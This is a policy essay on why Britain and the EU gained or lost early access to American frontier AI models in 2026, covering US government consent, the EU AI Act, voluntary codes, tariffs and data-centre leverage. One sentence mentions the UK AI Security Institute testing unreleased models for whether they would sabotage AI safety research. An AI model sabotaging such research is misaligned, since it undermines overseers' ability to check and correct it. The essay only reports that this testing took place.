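American labs often cooperate with foreign governments that can offer them something, such as expert testers, customers or computing capacity, but the US government can interrupt that cooperation. In 2026 Britain tested Anthropic's Mythos models early, although no law entitled it to, until Anthropic held back a new version in September. The EU began asking Anthropic for access in April and had to wait until September. OpenAI gave the EU its GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release. Both labs are Delaware companies run from San Francisco, so their legal seat can't explain why OpenAI was much quicker.

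### How Britain and the EU got access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, on 7 April. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic didn't release it publicly. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to use in repairing their own systems. Early members included Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026).

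Britain's AI Security Institute also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models in multi-step simulated cyberattacks. In a separate project with Anthropic, the institute tested unreleased versions of the model to see whether they would sabotage AI safety research. The institute can't compel a lab to hand over a model, so both sets of tests depended on Anthropic's agreement.

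The European Commission at first failed to get access, despite having held four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May. That month 30 members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to Virkkunen to demand access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

OpenAI took advantage of the gap by offering the European Commission its own restricted hacking model, ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, and security briefings from its engineers. According to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, OpenAI's lead negotiator was George Osborne, a former British finance minister, who also began contacting national governments.

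In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the two sides then argued for months over the terms. The US export order of 12 June also delayed access, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the EU lost its promised access only days after Anthropic had offered it. When the US government lifted the order on 30 June, Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American organisations.

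On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to approved partners on 1 September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that neither side has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. This matters because a version with stronger safeguards could seem less dangerous in tests than the one Anthropic's partners use.

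The contrast with GPT-6 Astra is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI had already released Astra when ENISA got it, whereas Anthropic has never made Mythos generally available. But OpenAI was also quicker in May, when its model was restricted.

### Britain loses its early access

In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before release but had given access to similar American organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

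The report appears to be correct. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. Anthropic announced that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners.

On 24 September, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first, and that it had a say "because they're American companies". According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a British official confirmed the report. Two days before the report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could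 withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover these models.

The official described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic may have held back Mythos 5.1 because of the same policy, though neither the company nor the White House has said so.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the restriction, so American labs could again give the institute early access without angering Washington (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

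### Why the EU waited longer than Britain

Expertise probably explains some of Britain's early lead. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. He called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity", whereas the British institute had a record of testing models. The EU is trying to catch up. It plans to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026, according to Techzine.

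But OpenAI offered the same untested European officials a model in May, and Anthropic left out the British testers in September even though they were no less expert than before.

A lab may also care what a government can do with the test results. The Commission can fine a lab, unlike the British institute, so a lab that lets the Commission test a dangerous model might be supplying evidence against itself. ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act's rules on models, which may have made it an easier partner for Anthropic. OpenAI had the same reason for caution but offered its model to the Commission anyway. It had a commercial motive to do so, since European governments were potential customers and were annoyed with its main rival.

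The AI Act seems to have mattered less than the dates suggest. In May the Commission's spokesperson, Regnier, said it would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. About five weeks after those powers began, ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The Next Web calls this one of the first clear examples of the system the Act was meant to create. But Anthropic had agreed in principle in June, and ENISA got the model through negotiation. The Act gives the power to evaluate models to the Commission, not ENISA. The Commission has not said whether the approaching deadline influenced Anthropic. The Act also doesn't apply in Britain, so it can't explain any cooperation there.

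US consent, as an explanation, fits more of the timeline. In May Washington opposed wider access to Mythos for security reasons, according to Schaefer. In June the export order blocked the access the EU had just negotiated. In July, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's sources said the government now decided which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner programmes, though the White House called participation voluntary. In September the White House turned to the British testers.

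Consent doesn't fully explain why OpenAI was quicker in May. US officials may have been less worried about OpenAI's model. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court at the time and may have wanted to avoid another dispute with the government, but there is no direct evidence of that motive.

In September Anthropic seems to have gone along with a White House request that had leverage behind it but no legal order. If Anthropic's legal seat had been in Ireland, it could have replied that it wasn't American, but its models and managers would still have been in the United States.

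### What the European market can achieve

The EU's leverage comes mainly from its customers. In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, used the term "Brussels effect" to describe how companies adopt EU rules worldwide because they want to sell in Europe and don't want to make two versions of a product. Apple, for example, switched the iPhone to a USB-C charging port in 2023, shortly before EU law required it, and made the change in other countries too.

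Two conditions matter most for an AI lab. The first is that leaving Europe must cost more than obeying. Suppose Fernlab, with its €6 billion of yearly sales in the EU, keeps 30% of that as profit:

$$0.30 \times €6 \text{ billion} = €1.8 \text{ billion}$$

Leaving would cost Fernlab €1.8 billion, so it would accept a rule that costs it €500 million a year but would have a reason to leave over one that costs €3 billion a year. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, which suggests the threat was partly a negotiating position.

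The second condition is that it must be difficult or expensive for a lab to treat Europe separately from the rest of the world. Training meets this condition because a lab normally trains a model once, so if EU law makes it document the training data or test for dangerous abilities, people elsewhere can benefit from the same work. Access is much easier to separate, since a lab can release a model in America and keep it out of Europe for months, or permanently.

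Meta's 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that could process images gave no rights to people domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. This put developers based in the EU at a disadvantage if they wanted to use the models directly, although Europeans could still use products that other companies built on them.

The EU had less market leverage over Mythos than over an ordinary chatbot, because Anthropic wasn't selling Mythos to the European public and few Europeans were allowed to use it. Banning it would have been a weak threat. The Commission could have threatened action against Anthropic's other products, but European companies relied on those.

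### Who signed the EU's code and the American accord

The Commission published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, which also binds companies that don't sign.

The White House obtained its own voluntary commitments in a September 2026 accord with leading American AI companies. Reuters reported that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The six are the five American companies in this table and the chipmaker Nvidia.

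| Company | Legal seat | EU code, 2025 | US accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Delaware | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Delaware | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Delaware | Refused | Signed |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Nevada (SpaceX: Texas) | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Signed, as SpaceX |
| Mistral AI | France | Signed | Not a party |
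| DeepSeek | China | Did not sign | Not a party |

Three of the American companies signed the whole EU code, as Mistral did, so a lab doesn't need a European seat to accept European commitments. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Meta refused because the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A year later, Meta accepted outside auditors when its own government asked it to.

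This could mean that a home government has more influence over its companies, but the two documents differ too much to prove it. The EU code covers copyright, and copyright rules are expensive for a company that trains on other people's work. The labs also signed the American accord after the cyber incidents of July 2026, when refusing a safety commitment would have looked worse than it did in 2025.

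The accord may be weaker than the AI Act. Under the accord, a company chooses and pays its own auditor, whereas the Commission can appoint experts itself and fine a company that won't let them in. But the US government can back a voluntary promise with export controls and federal contracts, as Anthropic learned in June. The administration has also moved closer to the EU on incident reporting. Its AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The AI Act requires something similar for the most advanced models.

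Anthropic had signed the EU code long before the Commission asked for Mythos, but signing didn't settle the argument over the model. In May, Sioli, the AI Office's director, could tell Parliament only that she hoped Anthropic would respect its commitments if it released Mythos to the general public.

### Tariffs as protection for American companies

A home government can protect its companies by threatening whoever regulates them. President Trump, for example, threatened tariffs over the EU's July 2026 fine on Google, which The Next Web puts at $1 billion. A tariff would fall on European carmakers and winemakers that have nothing to do with Google, giving them a reason to lobby the Commission on Google's behalf.

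US trade pressure has worked on at least one country. In June 2025 Canada was about to collect a new tax on large digital companies, most of them American. Trump broke off trade talks over it, and two days later Canada dropped the tax.

The evidence on the EU is more mixed. In September 2025 the Commission postponed another fine on Google after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly worried about the effect on a tariff deal. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, so American pressure seems only to have delayed it.

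US pressure on the EU has also extended to individuals and companies. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. That month the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner, from entering the country, accusing him of pressing American platforms to censor speech. The US Trade Representative also named European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in America if the EU didn't change course. A European seat can therefore make a lab a target in a trade dispute it did not start.

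So far these threats haven't stopped the Commission from enforcing the AI Act. It sent its first formal requests to AI companies in August 2026, weeks after the tariff threat, and then pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for more. It hasn't fined an AI lab under the Act yet, but its powers are new, so the lack of fines isn't good evidence that the threats have deterred it.

The threats may have had more effect on the law itself. The EU loosened parts of the AI Act in 2026, while Washington was treating European technology rules as a trade problem. But the Commission's stated reason was competitiveness, and more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had also called for a two-year pause in parts of the Act in July 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell which pressure mattered more, or whether the Commission decided against opening some cases.

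### Data centres as leverage

*What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) argues that American labs are short of computing capacity. A government with few AI companies of its own could host that capacity for them. In March 2026 Anthropic tightened the limits on paying customers at busy times because it didn't have enough. In May it agreed to pay its competitor xAI $15 billion a year to rent computers until 2029. A lab that will rent from a competitor would probably rent from Europe too.

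Shamir thinks that if labs depended on European data centres, staff and revenue, the US government would be less likely to cut Europe off, because doing so would hurt American companies. He gives the example of Nvidia, which Washington allowed to sell chips to China because the market was important. Europe would first have to deal with high energy costs, slow planning decisions and fragmented capital markets. He also wants Europe to cooperate with countries such as Japan and South Korea, which provide essential parts of the chip supply chain.

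Leicht describes two ways a host government could use data centres. One is to threaten the world's supply of the computing capacity that runs AI models. A group of countries that hosted 10% of it could raise prices everywhere, including in America, by turning their share off. He compares this to oil-exporting countries, which can have a lot of influence with less than a tenth of the world's oil.

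A government can also get a lab to cooperate by enforcing a contract. Suppose Fernlab promises France access to its newest model and builds a data centre near Lyon. If Fernlab breaks the promise, France can shut down the data centre. Leicht thinks that a lab's local staff, stock listing and intellectual property would give a government similar leverage. He expects labs to accept this risk because relying entirely on American data centres has become risky too.

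A reader commenting below Shamir's article objects that the June order worked because Anthropic obeyed the US government, and that Anthropic would have obeyed wherever its computers were. The reader adds that Nvidia's importance in China delayed export controls but didn't prevent them.

The objection is right about what happens once the home government issues an order. Suppose the US government orders Fernlab to stop serving Europeans, and France threatens to shut the company's Lyon data centre, which provides 10% of its capacity. Fernlab's managers in San Francisco could go to prison for ignoring the American order, so they would almost certainly obey it and accept the loss of the data centre. France would still have no access to Fernlab's newest model after shutting it.

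Hosting is more useful before Washington issues an order. Officials there would have to consider that an American company might lose a tenth of its capacity if they cut off Europe, and the company would have a strong reason to lobby against the cutoff. That might not have been enough in June, when the US government acted within days over what it saw as a security threat. It could matter more in a slower dispute, such as one over whether foreign testers may see a model before its release.
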